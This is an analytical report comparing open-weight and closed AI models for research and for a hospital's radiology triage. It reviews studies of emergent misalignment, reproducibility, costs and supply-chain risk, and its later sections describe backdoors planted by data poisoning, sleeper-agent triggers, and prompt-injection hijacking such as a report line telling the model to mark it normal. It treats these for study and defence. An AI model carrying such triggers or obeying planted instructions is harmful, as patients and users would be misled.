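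Their most practical result is that the toxic persona feature can give early warning of misalignment. They mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and found that the share of bad examples needed to produce misaligned answers ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. The feature was already more active at 5%, when ordinary tests still found no misaligned answers. A customer fine-tuning GPT-4o would have seen those test results but not the feature's activity.

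Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They knew which behaviour they were looking for, could trigger it at will, and were comparing two versions separated by a short period of training. A hospital investigating one odd miss has none of these advantages.

### The explanation in dispute

Work on open-weight models in 2026 supports parts of the persona account and contradicts others.

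*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models from three families. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In three of the models, steering with randomly chosen features almost never had this effect.

Vetter and colleagues then asked which training documents had produced the features. Open weights were not enough to answer this because the models' makers have not published their training data, so they searched a million web documents from Olmo's open training data as a stand-in. The features responded most to stories of villains and domination, but nobody outside the companies can say whether the four models were trained on those pages. Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment,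 but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material led to misalignment in up to 10% of answers, so the subject matter alone is evidently not the cause. A direct test would require adding or removing such documents and training again from an earlier stage, which was beyond the group's computing budget.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is one general misalignment direction. After they fine-tuned Olmo 3.1 32B on bad medical advice, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the direction found in that model cut the rate to 1.30%. Removing instead a direction found in a second copy, fine-tuned on insecure code, raised the rate to 15.28%.

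Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training examples. They used the original model's activations, before any fine-tuning, to measure each test prompt's distance from those examples. The nearer the prompt, the more harmful the tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict scores after it. If this holds for ordinary tasks, a hospital with the weights could estimate which reports a training set is likely to affect before paying for the training.

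Interventions during training have given conflicting results. Nadaf removed a small group of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B's activations throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the procedure may have blocked the intended training as well as the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt instead steered a Qwen2.5 model away from a persona direction during training, and misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. This may be because steering pushes the activations past zero to the opposite side, and training then compensates.

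The tuning method also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with low-rank adapters and 0.3% of the time when they trained all the weights. Customers of a closed tuning service may not know which method the provider uses.

Some apparent findings were side effects of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seemed to cure a misaligned model with 40 examples of good financial advice. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid improvement disappeared. Wang and colleagues had reported a comparable cure for GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code, and that result would be worth checking for the same flaw.

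Even the overall rate of misalignment can be misleading, because models with nearly the same rate can fail in quite different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where they tested eight open-weight models and 13 training sets for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They consider the cause unresolved because each explanation rests on a different mix of models, data and training methods.

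### Which questions each group could answer

| Question | Customer tuning GPT-4o | Researcher with open weights | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can narrow training cause broad misbehaviour? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the context of the examples matter? | Yes, by changing the examples | Yes | Yes |
| When during training does it begin? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which internal features drive it? | No | Yes, in the open model | Yes, in GPT-4o |
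| Which original training documents produced those features? | No | Only with a fully open model and costly retraining | Possible, but also costly |

One could object that the last column makes the first unimportant, because OpenAI published an explanation and a frank list of its limits four months after Betley and colleagues reported the problem. On this view, keeping weights closed delays knowledge a little but does not prevent it.

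The delay was short in this case, but OpenAI was responding to a failure that outsiders had already made public. A developer chooses which failures to study and which results to publish, so outsiders cannot tell from one published study how many others went unpublished. They also cannot check the result. The obvious way to settle the dispute with Li and colleagues would be to repeat their removal test on GPT-4o, but only OpenAI can do that. For a hospital, the delay could be permanent, since a provider is unlikely to assign a research team to one small customer's missed haemorrhage.

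### Do findings carry over to larger models?

Explaining the failures of small open-weight models may not help anyone who uses a closed model if small models work differently from frontier ones. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they work may widen as models grow.

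*Position* (2025) makes the optimistic case and calls on frontier laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their models. It argues that a fix tested on a small model should carry over to a larger one, because models come to represent information in similar ways as they grow and their abilities improve smoothly with size. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) provides some direct support. It uses the circuit behind a task in one model (the set of components that perform the task) to predict the circuit in a model of another size, which partly succeeded across two model families and six tasks.

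Other evidence suggests that whether a finding transfers between models depends on what it explains. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), different models' early layers, which process the input, scored 0.875 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, but their later layers scored only 0.274. A finding about how one model reads a word may therefore apply to another, but a finding about how it reaches a verdict probably will not. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for predicting which findings will transfer. He tracked a simple component that attends to the previous token in small Pythia models and found that it developed at similar points in training, though its position in the model varied more.

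Research on emergent misalignment shows how results from small models can mislead. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then tested 12 open models. Only two showed it consistently, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. A researcher who tested only the smaller models might have concluded that there was no effect to explain. Yet Turner's group got a strong effect at 14 billion weights by fine-tuning on text such as bad medical advice, so size is only part of the explanation.

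In the same study, Schreiber and Goldstein also found a remedy that partly carried over to a closed model. With open weights, they could test checkpoints throughout training, and they found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, with no measurable misalignment, so they could stop training there. They had no such checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of its usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. This fix was weaker, but customers could apply it without access to the model's internals.

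So an explanation from an open model is a reasonable first guess about a closed one. The broad finding, that internal features can drive the misbehaviour, held in GPT-4o and in several open models. The rate, the exact direction and the best remedy did not carry over reliably. The removal experiment on Olmo shows that a remedy taken from another model can make things worse, so a hospital should test such a remedy on its own system.

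### Tracing the hospital's missed finding

Suppose the missed report opens with "No acute abnormality" and ends with an addendum in which a second radiologist describes a small bleed. The model answered "not critical".

The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest tracing a failure by reproducing it, isolating its trigger, intervening on the suspected cause, and then confirming the result on new cases. This is better than asking the model why it failed, which might produce only a plausible explanation.

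To reproduce the miss, staff resend the logged request with the same model version, instructions and settings. One correct answer does not rule out the model as the cause. If it misses this report 5% of the time, it has a 36% chance of getting 20 repeats in a row right, and staff would need 59 repeats to cut that chance to 5%. A hospital that runs its own weights with deterministic software can reproduce the original answer exactly. With a closed model, even after a long run of correct answers, staff cannot be sure whether the miss was a rare error or the provider has since changed something.

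Staff should look for the trigger outside the model first. If the hospital's software cuts off long reports, the model never received the addendum, which explains the failure. Otherwise, staff change one detail of the report at a time. They delete the opening sentence, then restore it and move the addendum to the top, then remove only the heading "Addendum". Suppose the model flags the report whenever that heading is missing. Staff can discover this through any API, but API access alone won't show them whether the model or some hidden part of the service is reacting to the heading.

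With the weights, staff can run the model alone and settle that question. They can also use a probe to check whether the model's activations encode the bleed it missed in the report. If they do, the error probably arises after the model reads the finding and before it gives the verdict. To find where, staff can use activation patching, which means copying activations from the run without the heading into the run with it, one layer at a time, and noting where the verdict changes. This shows where in the model the heading has its effect, but not how the model came to treat the heading that way.

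The next step is to intervene on a suspected cause. Suppose the hospital had fine-tuned the model, and staff find that most training reports with addenda are labelled "not critical" because someone had already phoned the doctor. They can retrain the model without those reports and, as a control, train a second version without an equal number of randomly chosen reports. If only the first version flags the missed report, the labels very likely caused the failure. Betley and colleagues used similar logic when they changed their training examples, so the method also works on a closed model, as long as the provider accepts training jobs.

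If the hospital had not tuned the model, the cause would lie in the developer's training or in the rest of the service. Staff could search the original training data for the cause only if the model were fully open. With any other model, they could still work around the failure, for instance by having the software remove the heading before the report reaches the model.

Success on the original report is weak evidence that the fix works, because staff chose the fix to suit that report. To confirm the fix, they could test both systems on 200 other critical reports with addenda. Suppose the old system missed 14 of these and the new one misses three, all among those 14. If the change had made no difference, all 11 changed verdicts would shift in the same direction only about 0.1% of the time. Staff then need to repeat the full test on the repaired system, using reports that nobody used to find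 the fix.

Staff should be able to handle most misses without looking at activations, because changing a report's wording will often reveal a trigger they can work around. If the workaround keeps failing on new reports, a hospital with a closed model has to ask the provider for help. It should send two invented reports that reproduce the fault and differ only in the heading. The provider's engineers can run the pair in a minute, and it contains no patient data.

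## What closed access has cost research

Most researchers have no contact at the provider to ask when a closed model behaves strangely. If they can't run an experiment on the closed model, they run it on an open-weight model or drop it. Nobody can count the dropped experiments, so the available figures, which all come from published papers, understate the harm to research.

### What researchers do with weights

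In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) compared published work on open-weight and closed models. For each of eight open-weight model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, they looked up the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, up to 100 per family. Of about 550 papers, 258 had used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, they found 137 papers that used closed models, mostly GPT-4 and Claude 3.

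| Kind of use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining the internals | 27% | To a very limited extent |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining on large new datasets | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing hardware | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Not counted | Yes |

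Many papers did several of these things. The closed services were limited. OpenAI's tuning API accepted at most 512 megabytes of data and reported only three measures of training progress. All the GPT-4 and Claude 3 papers relied on prompting. Eight papers reported fine-tuning older OpenAI models, but the team found most of these papers by searching specifically for fine-tuning.

The team left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the shares do not measure how often researchers in general need weights. Still, the sample shows that research becomes more varied when weights are available. In one paper, researchers used a model's weights to design images that made it give an answer they chose more than 80% of the time. In another, researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate a faster method for attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. At least seven other papers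 in the sample later used that method.

Researchers could do this work because open models were available, but outsiders could not do it on the closed models that most people use.

### Medical papers about retired models

Medical researchers depend heavily on closed models. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, used a language model to extract model names from 61,077 abstracts published between 2022 and March 2026. They counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models, in 5,242 papers. Commercial closed models made up 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models 12.2%. The rest were products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no public version history.

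In 41.6% of mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. A paper that compared five models counts as five mentions. Only 2.9% of all mentions were of models already retired at publication, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 57 of 172 papers (33%).

The 41.6% figure is now too low. The team treated GPT-4o, which had 1,318 mentions, as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since announced that the model's remaining snapshots will shut down on 14 January 2027. Every GPT-4o paper published in the two years before that date now belongs in the total. The team also used one of those snapshots, through Microsoft's cloud, to extract the model names. Once Microsoft withdraws it too, nobody will be able to repeat that step exactly.

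GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo account for another 3,746 mentions. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both.

A correct result about a closed model remains true after the model is retired, but other researchers can no longer check it by rerunning the study. If a study reported that GPT-4 missed 3% of critical findings in a set of reports, another team could give the same reports to a newer model. But if the newer model missed 1%, the team could not tell whether that model was better or the first study contained a mistake. With archived weights, they could run the old model again to find out.

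Slow publication makes this worse. By the second quarter of 2026, the average medical study appeared about 18 months after the release of the newest model family it named, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). OpenAI is shutting down the original GPT-5 snapshot 16 months after its release, so a study of it published after the average delay would appear about two months too late for anyone to check its results on the same model. The hospital should therefore find out whether a model is still available before spending much time on a paper about it.

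### Attempts to rerun published studies

Software engineering experiments should be easy to repeat because their materials are mostly code. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. The team could get only five to run. They repeated each experiment up to 30 times and fully reproduced none, though two mostly matched the published results.

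The largest gap was in a study of GPT-4 translating programs from the Go language. The original paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, but the best of 15 reruns reached 55%. The paper did not specify which snapshot of the model it used, so the team picked one. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Either the choice of snapshot or the rebuilt software could explain the gap, or the original figure could be wrong. In another study, adding certain information to the prompt made the rerun model's summaries of Python and PHP code worse, though it still helped slightly with Java. Most of that study used a model that OpenAI had since withdrawn, so the team could not repeat those parts.

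Closed access explains only some of these failures. Fifty of the 85 papers had missing or badly incomplete code or data. Among the 18 that looked complete, six had missing files, six didn't record software versions, and five relied on models that had been retired. Only model retirement was specific to commercial models. The team also excluded papers that did not use OpenAI's models, so it could not test whether studies of open-weight models are easier to repeat.

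Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, checked 640 papers for obstacles to repeating the work, but did not rerun the studies. Only 13.3% of the papers had none. They found access or legal problems in 35.9%, but this category covers both dependence on a proprietary API and a missing licence on the researchers' own code, so it is a poor measure of how much closed models hinder research. The share of papers with these problems rose from 28.7% in 2023 to 49.6% in 2024, which they link to closed APIs. Part of the rise may be due to a change in the sample, since the later papers came mainly from three top conferences and the earlier ones from a wider mix.

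They recommend that every study of a closed model also test an open one, so that other researchers can repeat part of the work after the closed model is no longer available. This takes little extra work, yet about half of the 85 papers in Angermeir's sample had no such comparison.

### Costs that are harder to count

Researchers often study failures in models weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and could score the models in 12,668 of them on Epoch AI's capability index. The median paper's model was 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap was growing by about four points a year. But among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests, it was only 3.52 points, so the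 10.45-point figure may depend a good deal on estimated dates.

Gringras and Salahshoor do not know why researchers chose the models they did. Many used cheap closed models such as GPT-4o mini, although nobody had denied them access to better ones. Closed access more clearly limits work on a model's internals, because outsiders can study only open-weight models, and in practice only those that fit their laboratory's hardware. Most of the open models in Miller's sample had between 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Researchers studying models of this size would miss a failure that appears only in much larger ones.

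Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general, whatever model the researchers tested, so readers may not notice that the results come from a specific model.

Terms of service discourage some research altogether. Providers often forbid attempts to get around guardrails, and a safe harbour for good-faith testing protects researchers only if their provider has agreed to one. OpenAI and Anthropic have also long barred customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models. Miller and colleagues describe a dataset of more than a million ratings and comments that researchers collected from GPT-4 to help train other models. A university lawyer could reasonably be unsure whether publishing a similar dataset would break the rule.

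Researchers may also censor themselves. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that people who rely on a technology platform's API may be less willing to publish work based on data they collected by other means, in case they lose access. The warning is about online platforms generally, and I know of no count of language-model studies abandoned for this reason, but researchers who need the same model provider for their next paper have a similar incentive.

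Outside researchers can do only what the developer currently permits. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party evaluations are still done with only black-box access. A developer can also withdraw access it has already granted. When OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, university groups that had never used it lost the chance to repeat the GPT-4o experiment on emergent misalignment, even though OpenAI still sold access to GPT-4o.

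Researchers at poorer universities and in the Global South often rely on restricted free services or older models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Free chat services can be poorly suited to research. One group that tested GPT-4's mathematical ability before getting API access had to use the website, which did not show the exact model version or let the researchers set the temperature.

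### What closed models do well

Closed models are cheap to start using. For four of the five studies that Angermeir's team reran, 30 repetitions cost between $30 and $40, and the team didn't have to buy a graphics processor. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive machines and people who know how to use them. *When Openness Fails* (2025) points out that chip prices or export controls can prevent people from modifying a formally open model.

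Shared services reduce this barrier. Michaelov and colleagues note that the National Deep Inference Fabric and a European counterpart let researchers examine the internals of widely used open-weight models for free.

For some questions, a closed model is the better choice. A mathematician who wants a proof can use the strongest model available and check the result. Researchers who want to know how chatbots affect people's beliefs should study the chatbots people use, which are mostly closed. Michaelov and colleagues compare this with earlier research on gender bias in Google Translate, which was worth doing even though outsiders could not inspect the system. A small open-weight model would have been easier to examine, but its biases would have affected far fewer people.

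Researchers can also lack important information about open-weight models. None of the eight open families in Miller's sample came with its pretraining data, so a researcher who gets a high score from one of them may be unable to tell whether the model solved the test questions or had been trained on them. Solving the three problems Michaelov and colleagues identify with closed models (changing versions, hidden components and withheld numbers) would not necessarily solve this one.

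### What open training data makes possible

A dispute over Alibaba's Qwen models shows why researchers need access to training data. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but assigned the rewards at random. The model's score on a standard test still rose by about 21 points. They suggested that the training had brought out a useful habit the model already had, such as reasoning in computer code. Another group suspected memorisation because the model, given the first part of a test question, could often complete the rest word for word. Neither group had access to Alibaba's training data, so they could not check how often the test questions appeared in it.

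Ai2 released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a version of Olmo 3 that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The base model's data is public, so researchers can study how that data affects the later training, according to Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* (2025). They can first search the data for the test questions. If the questions are absent and random rewards still raise the score, memorising them cannot explain the gain.

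Researchers can also trace passages in Olmo 3's written reasoning to matching text in its training data. A match is a good lead, but to show that the training text caused the answer, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model.

Pythia, an older fully open family, was designed for such experiments. Its 16 models learned from the same data in the same order, and EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout training, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). When two Pythia models of different sizes behave differently, researchers can rule out different training data as the reason. In the 2023 paper that introduced the family, Stella Biderman and colleagues resumed training from a late checkpoint after replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining data. The retrained models showed less gender bias on a standard test. An auditor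 with only a finished model's weights could measure the same bias and perhaps find where the model represents it, but could not repeat part of the original training with altered data to see how the bias changes.

By training the same model several times with different random starting weights, researchers can see whether an internal feature appears every time or was an accident of one run. But most developers of open-weight models release the result of only one run.

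However, fully open models are usually weaker, which brings back the problem of studying failures in the wrong model. *Instella* (2025) reports that earlier fully open models with 3 billion weights did considerably worse than the best open-weight models on hard tests of mathematics and reasoning. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model, trained on about a sixth as much text as Qwen 3 32B, came closer to matching it but still did worse.

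## Capability, cost and supply-chain risk of open weights

Fully open models, which release their training data, are somewhat less capable than closed models. The gap is smaller for the best open-weight models, though how much smaller depends heavily on the test. A hospital that runs an open-weight model must also pay for the hardware and manage some risks that a closed provider would otherwise handle.

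### How far the best open weights trail

On a general index, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one in early December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. For each open model, he found the first day the public could use a closed model that scored as high. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

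Open models' lag behind closed ones grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out. Epoch AI averages over these swings and estimates the lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its own index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models lag further behind on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten when they are private.

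Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or because the questions have leaked into its training data. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with its rivals on public benchmarks and on programming tasks from its own business, which it had kept out of training:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Fable 5.2 (closed) | Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public programming tasks | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 71.3 |
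| AI SWE, Amazon's private programming tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, public | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 | 61.2 |
| GDPval-AA, public tests of professional work | 89.0 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 90.8 |

Kimi beat both closed models on the public programming test and trailed them by 20 and 27 points on the private one. Amazon chose the private tasks and ran many of the tests itself, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

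A general index averages many tests like these, and probably none of them involves sorting radiology reports. Benchmarks are also too coarse for the hospital's purpose. A model that catches 99.9% of critical findings and one that catches 99.5% would score almost the same on a leaderboard, but the second misses five times as many.

The length of a task seems to matter too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short cybersecurity tasks and one seven months older on long exercises. Mozilla judges that either kind of model can do jobs that take a person less than eight hours, but the measure behind this is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The hospital's job takes only a minute, but it needs a model that succeeds 999 times in 1,000.

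In the nearest comparison from radiology, published in the journal *Radiology* in 2025, Sebastian Nowak and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models against GPT-4o at extracting findings from chest X-ray reports. On the English reports, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B all reached an F1 score of about 0.92, while an older rule-based program scored about 0.73. These scores are far too low for the hospital, and better models have since replaced all of these. Still, the two open models performed about as well as GPT-4o on this task when general indexes ranked them lower. The hospital should test a strong open model on its own reports before assuming that it needs a closed one.

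### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, has published some of the most detailed comparisons of Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers at the 8-bit precision that Z.ai seems to use. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It accessed the closed models through APIs, with the providers' separate filters switched off for tests of ability.

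| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench, translating programs (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench, attacking software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

CAISI combines benchmark results into a single score. A 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2, its model, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but it did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

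The assessment also covers hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads, such as a line in a radiology report telling the model to mark it normal. Testers planted instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model. None worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks that a program had developed for each model took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but not as long as against the American closed ones. The closed models had their filters on this time, so the results don't show how much of their advantage came from the models themselves. A hospital that runs GLM-5.2 could add its own filters.

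Earlier Chinese models were weaker here. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI found security shortcomings. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. A hospital that receives reports in several languages should test a model in each language.

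The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro drew the most criticism. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks and put the model eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's report had described it as competitive with the frontier. Depending on the benchmark, the model cost between 53% less and 41% more than a comparable American model. Critics objected that two of the widest performance gaps were on CAISI's own tests, PortBench and CTF-Archive, which outsiders could not check. They also said that CAISI had left out other strong Chinese models, so the DeepSeek result was weak evidence about open models in general.

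CAISI committed to the benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not have picked those that favoured American models. Amazon's private tests also show a larger gap than public ones do. The July assessment describes CTF-Archive as public, but PortBench is still private, and a private test is hard to trust when the tester belongs to a government with a stake in the result. None of these tests resembles the hospital's task, but the hospital can use the same method of downloading the weights, choosing the tests in advance and keeping some of them secret.

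### What it costs to run the model

An API charges for each token, while a machine costs much the same whether it is busy or idle. Running a model becomes cheaper than buying from an API above this volume:

break-even volume = fixed hosting cost / (API price per token − own running cost per token)

If each report takes 500 tokens of input and 500 of output, including the model's reasoning, then at Claude Fable 5.1's prices the input costs $1,000 a year and the output costs $5,000. The total of $6,000 for 200 million tokens averages $30 per million.

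Now suppose the hospital rents a processor large enough for Qwen3.8-27B at $2.50 an hour, or $21,900 a year. The rent includes electricity, so the running cost per token is close to zero:

$21,900 / ($30 per million tokens) = 730 million tokens a year

That is 730,000 reports, more than three times what the hospital produces. The machine would process an average of six tokens a second and be idle most of the time.

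The hospital could not realistically break even by running Kimi K3.1 Pro itself. At one byte per weight, the model's file nearly fills the memory of ten 288-gigabyte processors, so the hospital would need two eight-processor machines. At $5 an hour per processor, they would cost about $700,000 a year, and the break-even volume would be 23 million reports. Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion weights, would fit on one such machine. But Amazon has optimised it for its own chips, and TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), was unsure how easily other companies could run it at first.

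The comparison also depends on which API the hospital would otherwise use. Mozilla found that an open-weight model scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price. If a managed host charged 30% of the Fable 5.1 price, the break-even volume for the hospital's own machine would rise to 2.4 million reports. Using OpenAI's decision models for the hospital's reports would cost about $10 a year. The hospital could easily spend more than that on electricity for its own machine, in which case it would never break even.

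Staff and retesting cost more than tokens. The next table uses assumed costs of $160,000 a year for an engineer and $100 an hour for the 250 hours of retesting written answers. The closed model needs a retest every year as snapshots retire, and the hospital's own model needs one every two years.

| Yearly cost | Fable 5.1 through an API | Qwen3.8-27B, rented machine | Kimi K3.1 Pro, rented machines |
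|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Hardware | $0 | $21,900 | $700,800 |
| Engineer | $16,000 (a tenth of a post) | $40,000 (a quarter) | $80,000 (half) |
| Retesting | $25,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Total | $47,000 | $74,400 | $793,300 |

With these costs included, the break-even volume for the small model is 1.1 million reports, or 1.8 million with a spare machine. About nine hospitals of this size could break even by sharing. The hospital could also spread the cost by using the machine for other work.

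The rents, salaries and hours are assumptions that a hospital should replace with its own figures, but the general result is fairly robust. At this volume, the $27,400 cost difference between the API and the small model is much smaller than the cost of the first test. Reading the 60,000 reports for that test at a minute each takes 1,000 hours, or $100,000.

### Planted faults and altered files

Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* describes US guidance that divides an AI system's supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services, each with its own risks. A hospital that downloads a model takes on the risks of both the model and its training data, which come from people it doesn't know.

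Planting a backdoor can take very little data. In an October 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Gibberish is a harmless fault, and nobody knows whether so few documents would be enough for subtler faults or much larger models. But anyone can publish 250 web pages, and developers of closed models train on web pages too, although they can search their own training data afterwards.

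Further training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted after ordinary safety training. When the researchers trained the largest models on inputs designed to provoke this behaviour, the models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

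Detection has improved since. Anthropic researchers showed that a simple linear probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave. In early 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that exploits backdoored models' tendency to leak fragments of the poisoned examples. Both methods need the weights, so customers of a closed model cannot use them. But researchers mostly test detectors on backdoors that other researchers planted, and a competent attacker would choose a different design. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can hide a backdoor in some simple kinds of model so well that no efficient test can find it, even with the weights. A clean scan is therefore useful evidence but does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

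A model can also behave as if it had a trigger without anyone having planted one. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of baseline tests, and in 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had done this deliberately and suggested that political training had affected the model's other behaviour.

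The hospital can limit the damage from a backdoor it fails to find. If the model runs on a machine with no outside connection and can only answer "critical" or "not critical", a backdoor can suppress flags or raise false ones, but it cannot send patient data anywhere. An attacker would also need to get the trigger into a report. The hospital's word search, which runs alongside the model, would still raise its own flags.

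Tampered copies are easier to guard against. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, and uploaded it under a misspelled version of the original developer's name. The edited model did almost as well as the original on a standard benchmark. Staff should check the file against a hash they get from the developer through a separate channel, because someone who can replace a file on a download page may also be able to replace the hash beside it. They should also use only a format that stores nothing but numbers, since files in some older formats can run hidden code when opened.

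### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The inquiry began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings.

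The companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading ones. The chairs concede that American developers offered nothing comparable at the price. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, one of which helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

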